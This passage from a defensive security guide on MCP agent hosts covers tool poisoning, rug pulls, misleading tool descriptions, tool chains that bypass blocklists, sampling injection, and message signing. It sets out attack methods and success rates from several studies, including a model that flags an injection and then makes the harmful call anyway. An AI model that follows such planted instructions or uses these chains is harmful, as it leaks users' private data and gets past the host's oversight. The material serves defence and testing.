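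4. Before skipping a prompt on the strength of `readOnlyHint`, limit the possible damage in another way. For a local server, deny write access to anything the tool doesn't need to change. For a server that passes requests to another service, use credentials there that permit only reading.
5. Keep showing the arguments of read-only tools that reach outsiders. A web search changes nothing, but the search text can contain Ana's salary.
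6. Don't treat `destructiveHint: false` as permission to send, publish or pay. These actions may only add something, but Ana may be unable to undo them.
7. Use `idempotentHint` only to decide about retries, and look up the outcome first if the call moves money.
8. Treat text from a closed-world tool as untrusted if strangers can write to the data behind it, as they can with a mailbox.
9. If two hints contradict each other, follow the more cautious one.
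10. Withdraw the relaxation when any hint changes, until somebody has reviewed the tool again. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) acknowledges a gap here: the gateway's fingerprint for detecting changed tools left out the annotations, so a server could change them without triggering a new review. To test for this, change one hint on a test server and leave the rest of the definition alone.

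## Catching tool definitions that mislead or change

Annotations are a small part of a tool definition. Most of the rest is ordinary text, and the model reads that text from every connected server before it chooses a tool.

An approval prompt therefore appears only when the model tries to make a call, after the definitions have influenced which tool it chose and what it put in the arguments. The prompt also names only the tool that the model is calling. If a definition from a recipe server leads the model to add private data to a payroll call, Ana's prompt will mention the payroll server but not the recipe server.

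Misleading text can also appear in the descriptions of a tool's individual inputs, which the model reads when it fills in the arguments. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, point out that the manipulation happens on the client side, in the model's reasoning, even though the tool runs on the server. The host is therefore the best place to catch it.

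### Three problems that need different checks

Suppose the description of `get_payslip` says that the tool fetches the user's payslip for a given month. Three things can be wrong with it:

- **Hidden instructions.** The description also contains text aimed at the model, such as an instruction to read a private file and copy it into an extra argument. This is tool poisoning.
- **A change after approval.** The definition is harmless when Ana's company reviews it, but the server later sends a different one. Security researchers call this a rug pull.
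- **A mismatch with the code.** The description contains no instructions and never changes, but the tool also sends each payslip to an analytics company. The developer may simply have forgotten to update the text.

| Problem | Reading the definition | Comparing it with the approved copy | Comparing it with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Finds them if the reviewer sees all the text | Finds only those added since approval | Adds little, because the problem is in the text |
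| Change after approval | Shows the new text but not that it is new | Finds it | Finds it only if the new text is false |
| Mismatch with the code | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the code is available |

### How often models follow hidden instructions

In the most recent large test, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) gave 18 models access to an honest server and a malicious one, and tried 45 attack scenarios. They repeated this with eleven agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and without a framework as a baseline. The tools really ran, and a separate server recorded any test secrets that reached it.

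The attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of tests, but the successes varied in severity. In 64.9 percent of them, the researchers confirmed only that the agent sent a call to the attacker's tool. In another 23.0 percent, the agent also contacted the attacker's address, and in the remaining 12.1 percent, a secret arrived there. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 3 percent of all tests. These rates aren't for tool definitions alone, because only 26 of the 45 scenarios targeted the tool's description and some of the others used tool results.

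Attacks succeeded in 0.4 percent of tests with Claude Fable 5, 1.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7 percent with Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway, so a warning in the model's answer doesn't prove that the attack failed.

Most frameworks made almost no difference to the attack success rate, which was between 23 and 26 percent in nine of the twelve setups. An audit of the code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of them. Two frameworks did better by accident. Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, which lowered its rate to 16.6 percent, and AG2 restricts how tools are executed, which lowered its rate to 4.6 percent. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them.

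A scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, along with 7.2 percent of 125 harmless descriptions. Afsar cites a study of existing MCP scanners in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts. A scanner can help a reviewer decide what to read first, but a clean result is weak evidence that a definition is safe.

### Whether the client makes a difference

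Huang and colleagues began with threat modelling, a systematic search for what could go wrong. They listed 57 threats across five parts of an MCP system and scored each out of 50, based on factors such as damage and ease of attack. Tool poisoning scored 46.5, near the top, though they acknowledge the scores are subjective.

In November 2025, researchers tested seven clients against a malicious server on the same machine. For each attack, they connected a poisoned tool, made a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and watched what the client did. "Unsafe" means the attack finished undetected, and "partial" means it ran with warnings or limits.

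| Client | Read private files | Log the use of other tools | Disguise a link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

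Huang and colleagues recommend Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work. The table gives little reason to prefer Cline over Continue or Gemini CLI, since Cline ran a remote script and the other two didn't. They also report a 0 percent attack success rate for Claude Desktop, which matches the table only if the partial result doesn't count as a successful attack.

They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't separate the two because the clients didn't all use the same model. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cursor used its default selection of models. When Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the file-reading attack, they did so because the model refused. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models through every framework, so they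 have stronger evidence that resistance comes mainly from the model. However, they tested libraries, and a finished application can add its own protections.

The applications differed in what they showed the user. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed all the arguments in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen text could be out of view. Cline and Gemini CLI partially checked tool definitions before accepting them, and the other five applications didn't check them at all.

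### MCPSecBench

In the February 2026 revision of *MCPSECBENCH*, a benchmark from 2025, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) sort 17 attacks by where the weakness lies and run each applicable attack 15 times per platform. The table shows average success rates in percent, without added defences.

| Weakness | Examples | Claude Desktop (Opus 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Prompt injection, confusion between tools | 33.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
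| Protocol | Altering messages in transit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Server | Tool poisoning, rug pulls, imitated names | 78.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Host | Vulnerable client software, escape from a sandbox | 58.3 | 75.0 | 81.7 |

In tests by Yang and colleagues, tool poisoning succeeded every time on Claude Desktop, Cursor and OpenAI. Rug pulls succeeded in 93.3 percent of runs on Claude Desktop and Cursor, and in 73.3 percent on OpenAI. The researchers also tested two added defences. One stopped 4.4 percent of tool poisoning attacks, and the other doesn't cover tool poisoning. The two defences stopped 4.4 and 13.3 percent of rug pulls.

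The attack success rates of 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 come from two studies that used different attacks and counted success differently, so they can't show how much the model improved. The later study, which tested Opus 4.8, also found a rate of 49.7 percent for Amazon Nova Pro, so a host that lets users choose their model can't count on strong resistance.

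### Descriptions that don't match the code

Model resistance doesn't help when a definition looks entirely normal but is false. In June 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often this happens. (This is a different team from the one behind SpellSmith.) Their program, DCIChecker, works in four steps:

1. It finds each tool in a server's source code and extracts the name, input format and description that the model would see.
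2. It collects the tool's main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and code are consistent. In a separate prompt, it asks whether they are inconsistent.
4. If the two answers differ, a third prompt compares the reasons and decides.

The two prompts offset each other's bias. On a set of real tools that people had checked, the prompt about consistency found only 47 percent of the mismatches when used alone. The prompt about inconsistency found all of them, but 21 percent of its alarms were false.

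DCIChecker examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. It flagged 1,907 (11.2 percent) of the 17,030 tools that had descriptions. Of the servers, 775 (35 percent) had at least one flagged tool.

| Kind of mismatch | Share of flagged tools |
|---|---|
| The description claims functions that the code lacks | 35.4% |
| The description omits a function, describes a different task or is too vague | 39.8% |
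| The description omits a side effect, such as changing files, using heavy resources or sending data out | 24.8% |

In one of the cases more serious for users, a tool was described as asking for approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. In another, a tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

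To measure DCIChecker's errors, Shi, Zhang and colleagues checked by hand 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flags were wrong, and five of the passed tools had a mismatch. From this sample, they report that 96 percent of flags were correct and that DCIChecker found 97.5 percent of the mismatches.

The second figure is too high for the full collection, where DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If it missed five mismatches in every 200 tools it passed, it missed about 380 overall and found roughly 83 percent of all mismatches. This estimate rests on only five errors, so it is rough, but it suggests that the true share of misleading descriptions is closer to 13 percent than 11.

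The method also needs the source code, and for a remote server it can't confirm that the operator runs the published version.

### Safe tools that are dangerous together

A reviewer who reads tool definitions one at a time can miss a risk that comes from combining the tools, even if each definition is accurate. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool refuses a list of dangerous commands but doesn't check the contents of files it runs. An attacker can therefore use the first tool to write a forbidden command into a file and the second to run it.

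SCAN-MCP looks within a server for chains that lead from untrusted input to a sensitive operation. A language model helps match each tool to its code and suggests which tools could supply something that another tool uses, such as a file or a saved setting. Fixed rules then discard chains that don't fit the pattern. SCAN-MCP analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved more than one tool.

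These reports are not all confirmed flaws. The researchers tested all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers in a sandbox and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. The harmful effect never appeared when they ran only the last tool in each confirmed chain, so a reviewer who tested only that tool would have missed all 19. The sample is weaker evidence about large servers, because those with at least 50 tools produced 31 percent of the chain reports in the full collection but none of the 20 tested.

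One confirmed attack chain used a browser tool to open an attacker's page, click on it and upload a private file. The vendor first treated the report as out of scope but fixed the problem about two weeks later.

Zha and colleagues assume that servers are honest, and they exclude chains that cross from one server to another. Connecting an agent to both a payroll server and a mail server makes such a chain possible, so a new tool on either server can make a previously approved tool dangerous even if the approved tool's definition stays the same.

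### Noticing a change after approval

Many clients don't tell the user when a definition changes. *MCP-38*, a list of MCP threats published in March 2026, attributes rug pulls to the protocol's lack of integrity checks for tool definitions.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) explains that the official registry keeps versions of a server's own description, packages and addresses, but not of its tool definitions. According to Afsar, a study that followed 19,099 registry entries for 89 days found that only 8.6 percent had their descriptions rewritten. This suggests that reviewing each change would be manageable, though tool definitions may change more often than the registry's text.

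The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposed extension to MCP that makes such changes visible. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The provider puts the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions into one definition and signs it with a private key.
2. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, which it gets from a trusted source such as a key registry. It can hide or block a tool that fails.
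3. The user approves the tool and its permissions. The client stores the version, the permissions and a fingerprint of the definition.
4. When the definition arrives again, the client compares it with the stored record. A new version needs new approval. If the version is the same but the fingerprint differs, the client logs possible tampering and also asks again.
5. A provider that wants more permissions must issue a new version, which triggers another approval.

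The paper uses "tool poisoning" to mean a tool that impersonates another provider's tool. A signature can stop impersonation, but it doesn't stop a provider from hiding instructions in its own tool definition and signing it.

ETDI also doesn't specify what a client should do when a server offers an older version of a tool definition. The sample code logs a warning and, unless a local policy blocks the tool, stores the older version as approved. An attacker who controls the server could then reintroduce a genuine, signed definition with a known flaw. A client should refuse older versions unless an administrator has requested one.

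The evidence for ETDI is a security argument, sample code and a public demonstration, with no measured results. There is little sign that anyone has adopted it. The November 2026 audit of agent frameworks found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in the versions it examined, so none of them used ETDI's signature checks for that purpose.

A host can store a fingerprint of each approved tool definition and withhold the tool if the fingerprint changes. This practice, known as pinning, provides much of the benefit of signed definitions without having to wait for providers to sign them. A signature adds evidence of who made the change.

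### What signatures and fingerprints miss

Pinning protects whatever definition the reviewer approved. If that definition contained a hidden instruction the reviewer missed, the fingerprint will keep matching and the instruction will stay.

A tool's code can also change while its definition stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool whose provider later makes it search the user's documents and upload some of them, without changing its name or version. ETDI would not necessarily catch this. The signed definition can include a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface, but the fingerprint covers only the form of requests and answers, and the provider can add the theft without changing that form.

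A tool can still leak data even when both its code and its definition are signed. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool that read text from images as advertised, but also kept data from earlier calls and added it to later requests to an approved destination. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts where tools can send data, blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved address in every trial but missed this leak in every trial. Each configuration had only three trials, but more would be unlikely to change the result, because the guard checks a request's destination, not its contents.

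Testing a tool's behaviour can catch some of what a fingerprint misses. *ProbeID* (2026) records a tool's answers when the host first admits the tool and compares later answers with that record. One tool's behaviour drifted even though its pinned version showed no change. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, checking behaviour at the time of use cut corrupted calls from 93 to 20. A malicious tool could still pass by behaving well during the checks.

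### Reviewing new and changed definitions

Use test accounts and invented data for the steps that run a tool.

1. Save the full tool list as the host receives it from an ordinary user's account, since a server could send reviewers a cleaner one. Display invisible characters, and read the input descriptions as well as the main one.
2. Look for text that gives the model orders instead of describing the tool. Mentions of other tools, private files, secrecy or priority over other servers all need an explanation. Run a scanner too, but don't approve a definition just because the scanner found nothing.
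3. Ask why the tool needs each input. `get_payslip` needs a month, but it has no obvious use for a free-text note.
4. Compare the description with the code, especially where the code writes files, changes settings or contacts other services. If the code isn't available, record that the approval relies on the operator's word.
5. Review the tool together with those already approved, including tools on other servers. Look for one tool that can write, fetch or select something that another will run or send. Try suspicious combinations in a sandbox.
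6. Store a fingerprint of the whole definition, including annotations and permissions, with the reviewer's name and the date. For a local server, pin the exact versions of the program and its dependencies as well.
7. Have the host check the fingerprint whenever it receives a tool list, before the model reads it. To test this, change one word in an input description on a test server. The host should withhold the tool, and it should do the same if the server returns an older version.
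8. Show the reviewer exactly what changed, and send the request to someone responsible for the server, not to a user in the middle of a task. If the server has added a tool or a permission, repeat step 5.
9. Repeat the behaviour tests on a schedule, even for definitions that haven't changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends tying approval to the exact content and also checking every server regularly, because concentrating on servers that changed in the past misses too many later changes.
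10. Put a harmless instruction in a test definition, such as one to call a dummy tool, and make an unrelated request. Check the dummy tool's log and not just the model's answer. Repeat the test whenever the host switches to a different model.

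## Authenticating and encrypting individual messages

A stored fingerprint lets the host detect changes to a tool definition. It doesn't protect the calls and responses that later pass between Ana's agent and the payroll server, and TLS may not protect them along the whole route.

TLS protects one connection between two machines, but Ana's request may cross three. Her laptop connects to a device that inspects the company's outgoing traffic, the device connects to the payroll provider's gateway, and the gateway connects to the payroll server. The device and the gateway each decrypt the request and encrypt it again for the next connection. Whoever controls either one can read Ana's salary or replace her bank account number without the client or server detecting it. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) gives paths like this one as a reason to protect the message itself.

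Gateways often terminate TLS connections for ordinary reasons such as routing. Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes a load balancer that has to decrypt each database request and search its body to find which region should handle it. With MCP's newer headers, the load balancer no longer has to search the body, but it still has to terminate the TLS connection because TLS encrypts headers too.

### Codes and signatures

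A sender can attach a value to a message that lets the receiver detect changes, no matter how many connections the message has crossed. The sender can produce this value in two main ways.

A message authentication code requires the sender and receiver to share a secret key. The sender runs the key and the message through a function, such as HMAC-SHA256, and attaches the result to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two results. If a gateway changes one digit of the account number, the results no longer match, and the gateway can't calculate a matching code without the key.

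The other way is a digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can make.

With a shared key, anyone who can check a code can also create one. If Ana's company and the payroll provider disagree about whether her agent asked for a new bank account, a code can't settle the dispute, because either side could have produced it. Someone who breaks into the payroll server could also use the shared key to impersonate the client. Backman and colleagues therefore recommend digital signatures or a secure key agreement where possible. A code is still adequate if two parties trust each other and only want to detect changes to messages in transit.

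### Stopping replays

A valid message stays valid when someone sends it again. An attacker who records a signed request to pay an invoice could resend it and have the invoice paid twice, even without being able to alter it.

A timestamp limits how long an attacker can replay a copied message, because the receiver rejects messages older than, say, 30 seconds. A nonce, a random value that the sender uses only once, lets the receiver reject a copy that arrives within that time. Without timestamps, the receiver would have to remember every nonce forever. The authentication code or signature has to cover both values, or an attacker could replace them.

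Since July, any machine that runs an MCP server can handle any request. The machines therefore need a shared record of nonces, or an attacker could send a copy of a request to a machine that hasn't seen the original.

An honest client that retries after a dropped connection uses a new nonce, so the server still needs an idempotency key to recognise the retry.

### Three weaknesses in MCP

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, proposed building message authentication into MCP. They analysed the specification as it stood in late 2024 and described three weaknesses:

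- **Unverified capabilities.** A server declares its own capabilities, and the client has no authority with which to check them. A server that first claims only to provide data could later ask the host's model to write text.
- **Sampling without a stated origin.** With Sampling, a server can send a prompt marked with the "user" role, so the model receives it in the same form as the user's own words. None of the three hosts they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) showed users which prompts came from a server.
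- **Trust that spreads between servers.** An answer from one server can lead the model to call another, and the protocol doesn't track which server supplied which text.

They argue that fixing individual servers can't remove these weaknesses, because they come from the protocol.

Their main example of an unverified capability is wrong. It shows a server declaring `sampling` when the connection starts, but under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), part of the specification at the time, the client declares it. The November 2025 version kept this rule and also barred servers from sending sampling requests that use tools to clients that hadn't declared support for them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A host can therefore block sampling without any certificate.

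The 2024 page also recommended that users be able to see, edit and deny each sampling prompt. A host that followed this advice would have shown Ana the server's text before the model read it. But the advice wasn't binding and didn't require the host to label the text's source, so the criticism of Sampling is fair. The problem has shrunk since July. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a server now requests sampling in its response to a client's request, so the client can identify which server and call the sampling request came from.

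### The 847 scenarios

Maloyan and Namiot built a test framework called ProtoAmp to measure how much these weaknesses matter. Of its 847 attack scenarios, 312 came from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing collections of attacks on agents. The other 137 were new and covered sampling and attacks that cross from one server to another.

The attacks ran against five servers. Four handled files, code repositories, a database and Slack messages, and the fifth was deliberately hostile. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, the models also used the same tools through direct function calls, without MCP. Both setups used the same injected text and prompting method, and had matched network delays.

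The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column is for AttestMCP, the extension that Maloyan and Namiot propose.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data | 31.2 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| Manipulated tool answers | 28.4 | 52.1 | 14.2 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7 | 61.3 | 8.7 |
| Injection through Sampling | not applicable | 67.2 | 11.3 |
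| Overall | 26.4 | 52.8 | 12.4 |

Adding servers raised the attack success rate from 47.8 percent, when the only server was compromised, to 78.3 percent, when one of five was. Sampling attacks succeeded 58.3 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 72 percent against the other two models.

The abstract gives the increase caused by MCP as 23–41 percent. In the table, the increases run from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, or from 53 to 211 percent relative to direct calls, so the abstract's range is wrong either way. The overall figures for MCP and direct calls also cover different attacks, because direct calls have no equivalent of Sampling. This makes little difference, since the simple average of the three shared attack types under MCP is 53.7 percent.

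It is harder to explain why MCP should raise the rate at all. A model reads only the text that the host makes from protocol messages. If the tools, the injected text and the prompting were the same, something else in the model's input must have differed, and the paper doesn't identify it. Direct function calls also put every tool's answers into one context, so the lack of separation isn't specific to MCP. The difference may come from how the two test programs arranged the text, so the doubling is weak evidence about MCP as a protocol.

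The models are also from 2024. Shaikh and Montaruli's more recent tests found very large differences between models, so the rates in this table are a poor guide to what a current host would face.

### AttestMCP's certificate and message fields

In AttestMCP, an outside authority certifies what a server may do. Adapted to the payroll server, the certificate would look like this:

```json
{
  "capability_cert": {
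    "server_id": "payroll-server",
    "capabilities": ["resources", "tools"],
    "issued_by": "example-authority",
    "issued_at": 1796428800,
    "expires_at": 1827964800,
    "signature": "(signature in base64)"
  }
}
```

Each message then carries an extra block, here named `mcpsec`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_payslip", "arguments": { "month": "2026-11" } },
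  "mcpsec": {
    "server_id": "payroll-server",
    "timestamp": 1796472000,
    "nonce": "(32 random bytes)",
    "hmac": "(code in base64)"
  }
}
```

The client rejects a message if the code is wrong, the timestamp is more than 30 seconds old or the nonce has appeared before. It stores 1,000 nonces per server. At more than about 33 messages a second, it would start to discard nonces from messages less than 30 seconds old, and could then accept a copy of one of those messages.

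Companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would run the authorities and recognise one another's certificates. An authority would check that a commercial developer controls its web domain, or that an open-source developer controls the account that publishes the package. These checks establish who runs a server, but not whether it needs the capabilities in its certificate. An authority would revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency and within 24 hours otherwise.

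Unlike a TLS certificate, this one also has no field for a key. An impostor could present a copy of the payroll server's certificate, and the authority's signature would still be valid. The code on each message is meant to prove the server's identity, but the paper doesn't explain how the two sides agree on the key for that code or how the key relates to the certificate. A developer would have to settle both before implementing the design.

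Clients can adopt AttestMCP in three modes:

- **Permissive:** the client accepts a server without credentials and warns the user. This is the default while servers migrate.
- **Prompt:** the client asks the user before it uses such a server.
- **Strict:** the client refuses it.

An attacker might try a downgrade, removing the protection so that the two sides continue without it. The client therefore remembers which servers have presented valid credentials and warns the user if one of them stops. The warning doesn't block anything, and the client has no record of a server it is connecting to for the first time. That first contact is often careless, since 73 percent of the 127 installation guides that Maloyan and Namiot surveyed told users to run a server straight from a GitHub address without checking the code. Maloyan and Namiot also acknowledge that users will stay in permissive mode if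 most servers remain unsigned, which would cancel the benefit.

The added delay is too small to be an obstacle. The median was 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the result of the certificate check, while a model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond.

### How much authentication contributed

AttestMCP adds certificates and message authentication codes, labels sampling requests with the server they came from, and restricts the flow of data between servers. These measures were tested together, as an add-on to the client, so the results don't show how much each one achieved, although the results for different attack types give some indication.

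Authentication can't stop an attack in which a genuine server delivers a document with a hidden instruction, because the server's authentication code on the message is correct. The attack's success rate still fell from 47.8 to 18.4 percent, so some other part of the defense package must be responsible, perhaps the requests for the user's approval.

An authentication code reveals changes made to a message in transit. But the attacker in this study controls a server, and a server with valid credentials can attach a correct code to a misleading answer. Maloyan and Namiot list this case among those that AttestMCP doesn't address.

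**Spread between servers.** Here the protection comes from isolation, which they also measured separately:

| Rule for data moving between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user for permission by default, but the main results use the attack success rate for a complete ban, 8.7 percent. With the default setting, the rate should be 31.7 percent, which would raise the simple average of the four attack types from about 13 to about 19 percent. Under a complete ban, more than a third of the agent's tasks also go unfinished. The 31.7 percent rate depends on users reading every request carefully, and the researchers acknowledge that real users may click "Allow" out of habit.

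A host can apply either rule without certificates or codes. It has to enforce the rule in software, because telling the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation only reduced attack success from 61.3 to 47.2 percent.

The success rate of injection through sampling fell from 67.2 to 11.3 percent. The label showing where a prompt came from probably helped, but the client can add that label itself because it knows which connection the request arrived on.

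The overall result also doesn't fit the rows above it, because no weighting of the four attack types produces both 52.8 percent without AttestMCP and 12.4 percent with it. If 52.8 is right, the figure with AttestMCP should be at least 13.8. The discrepancy is small, and most of the reduction may well be real, but little of it can be due to message authentication. The researchers also didn't test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and tried to get around it.

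### A later version without a handshake to rely on

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, describes a later AttestMCP that divides the work more clearly. The host first builds a table of the tools and arguments allowed in the session, before the model reads any untrusted data. The table then stays fixed. For each call, the software does the following:

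1. It recalculates the message code and rejects the call if the code doesn't match.
2. It looks the tool up in the table and rejects the call if the tool isn't there.
3. It checks the arguments against the allowed ones.
4. It runs the tool and records the call in a log.

Like an access token, the code can't show whether the user wanted a call, as Maloyan states. The table limits the damage. It works like Enclawed's closed list of tools but also restricts their arguments.

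The code is calculated as

HMAC(session key, session ID ‖ tool ‖ hash of the arguments)

where ‖ joins the parts together. This formula includes neither a timestamp nor a nonce, so two identical calls in one session get the same code. The thesis has a separate replay check with both values, but something must also protect them against alteration, or an attacker could attach fresh ones to an old call.

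The two sides agree on the session key when they initialise the connection, and MCP has since removed that step, along with sessions. Anyone who wants this design under the current version has to arrange the key in some other way, or let each side sign with its own private key. The permission table is easier to keep, because a host can build one at the start of each task without any help from the protocol. (*SMCP* (2026), another proposed extension, also combines authentication with policy rules.)

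### Signing a request with HTTP Message Signatures

A developer who wants signatures today can use RFC 9421, a general web standard described by Backman and colleagues. It has been a proposed Internet standard since February 2024. It works with both shared keys and digital signatures, and it needs no session.

The signer chooses which parts of the message to cover, writes them out in a standard form and signs the result. Two extra headers carry the list of covered parts and the signature. The standard leaves the choice of parts to each application. UCP's *Message Signatures*, which belongs to the Universal Commerce Protocol for shopping agents, makes that choice for MCP requests. A payroll request in that style, with an expiry time added, might look like this (line breaks added, other headers left out):

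```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: payroll.example
Content-Type: application/json
Idempotency-Key: (random value)
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(hash of the body):
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "content-digest" "content-type" "idempotency-key")
                 ;created=1796472000;expires=1796472060
                 ;keyid="office-2026"
Signature: sig1=:(signature):
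```

`@authority` is the host name. Because the signature covers it, nobody can send the same signed request to another server.

The signature covers the body only through the `Content-Digest` header, which contains the body's hash, so the server has to check the signature and then compare the hash with that of the body it received. If it skips the comparison, an attacker can replace the body without changing the header, and the signature will still verify.

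Richer explains that the standard signs selected parts of a message rather than its raw bytes, because intermediaries and web software often change the bytes before either end can see them. The signature therefore stays valid after harmless changes, such as a different order of headers. But if a gateway reads the JSON body and writes it out again with different spacing, the hash no longer matches, so UCP forbids intermediaries from doing this. A gateway that has to change a message must sign the new version itself, and the server then has to trust the gateway.

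The parts of a message that the signature doesn't cover can still be altered. If the payroll server uses an access token to identify Ana, it should require the signature to cover the `Authorization` header as well.

UCP handles replays through the idempotency key. If a request has the same key and body as one the server has already received, the server returns its earlier response without repeating the action. If the key is the same but the body differs, the server rejects the request. If the server can't reach its record of keys, it rejects every request that depends on them.

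The server must keep idempotency keys for at least 24 hours, and UCP recommends 48. UCP doesn't require an expiry time on ordinary signatures, and it recommends changing signing keys every 90 days. So a copy could arrive after the server has deleted the idempotency key but while the signature is still valid. An expiry time shorter than the storage period prevents this if the server enforces it.

Responses need protection too, since an altered one can carry instructions to the model. UCP recommends but does not require signatures on responses about payments and completed purchases, and makes them optional for catalogue searches, although an agent reads both. The web standard lets a server include parts of the request in the signature on its response, so that nobody can pass off a genuine response to one request as the response to another.

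MCP's July release added no message signatures to the core protocol. Schemes such as UCP's work only if both the client and the server support them, and a server without that support will ignore the extra headers.

### Keeping the gateway from reading

A signed message is still readable. To hide Ana's salary from the gateway, the client has to encrypt the message so that only the payroll server can decrypt it. This is end-to-end encryption, and for agents it exists mostly in drafts and vendors' own specifications.

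Two of the drafts use Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an Internet standard that lets group members agree on keys and replace them when somebody joins or leaves.

*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a messaging network for protocols such as MCP and A2A. Routing nodes forward each message by its name. An optional layer, MLS, keeps the contents encrypted even at points where TLS ends, so the nodes can read only the routing details. Without MLS, every node can read the contents. SLIM also has its own message format and connections, so both sides need software that supports it.

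Chapman (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, covers A2A and leaves tool calls to MCP. It could protect what Ana's agent tells a mortgage broker's agent, but not her call to the payroll server. Inside the encryption, each message is a signed object with an ID, and the receiver must check, in this order:

1. The object has the right format.
2. Its signature is valid.
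3. The party that signed it is also the party that sent it.
4. It hasn't expired.
5. The receiver hasn't already accepted an object with the same ID from the same signer.
6. The receiver permits the purpose that the object declares.

It is easy to forget to compare the signer with the sender. In a group of agents, one member could send an object that another member signed, and the signature would still be valid. The receiver can also check the signature after the session ends, which gives it lasting evidence of what the signer stated. Chapman published this as an individual draft, so it is not a standard.

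Microsoft has a specification of its own, AgentMesh Wire 1.0. It uses X3DH and the Double Ratchet, the methods behind the messaging app Signal.

| Protection | Can a gateway read the message? | Can it alter the message unnoticed? | Can the receiver prove who sent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS alone | Yes, if it ends the connection | Yes, if it ends the connection | No |
| Shared-key code | Yes | No, unless it has the key | No |
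| Digital signature | Yes | Only the unsigned parts | Yes, for the signed parts |
| End-to-end encryption with MLS | No, but it sees the endpoints, size and timing | No | Yes, if the message has its own signature, as in Chapman's draft |

Encryption also prevents useful checks on the contents of messages. If the company's gateway can't read the tool's name, the host or the payroll server has to control who may call `change_bank_account`. A device that searches outgoing traffic for salary data won't find any in encrypted messages, even when a hijacked agent is sending it to an attacker.

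The choice therefore depends on who runs the machines in between. If they all belong to Ana's company and the payroll provider, TLS on every connection may be enough for reading payslips, with signatures added for calls that change a bank account or pay money. If an outside company runs one of them and shouldn't see salaries, end-to-end encryption is the better choice, even though it prevents inspection along the way. In each case the keys should stay in the host's code, outside the model's context, so that injected text can't make the model reveal them.

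### Testing for alteration, replay and downgrade

Use your own client, server and gateway, with test keys and harmless actions.

1. List every point between the client and the server where TLS ends, and who runs it. Send a request with a unique phrase and search each machine's logs for it. With end-to-end encryption, the phrase should appear only at the two ends.
2. At the test gateway, change one character in an argument. The server should refuse the request. Then change the body and update `Content-Digest` to match, which should make the signature check fail.
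3. Change each header that affects the server's behaviour, one at a time. If the server accepts a change and acts on it, the signature should cover that header.
4. Alter an answer on its way back. The client should discard it before the model reads it. Do the same with a correctly signed answer to a different request.
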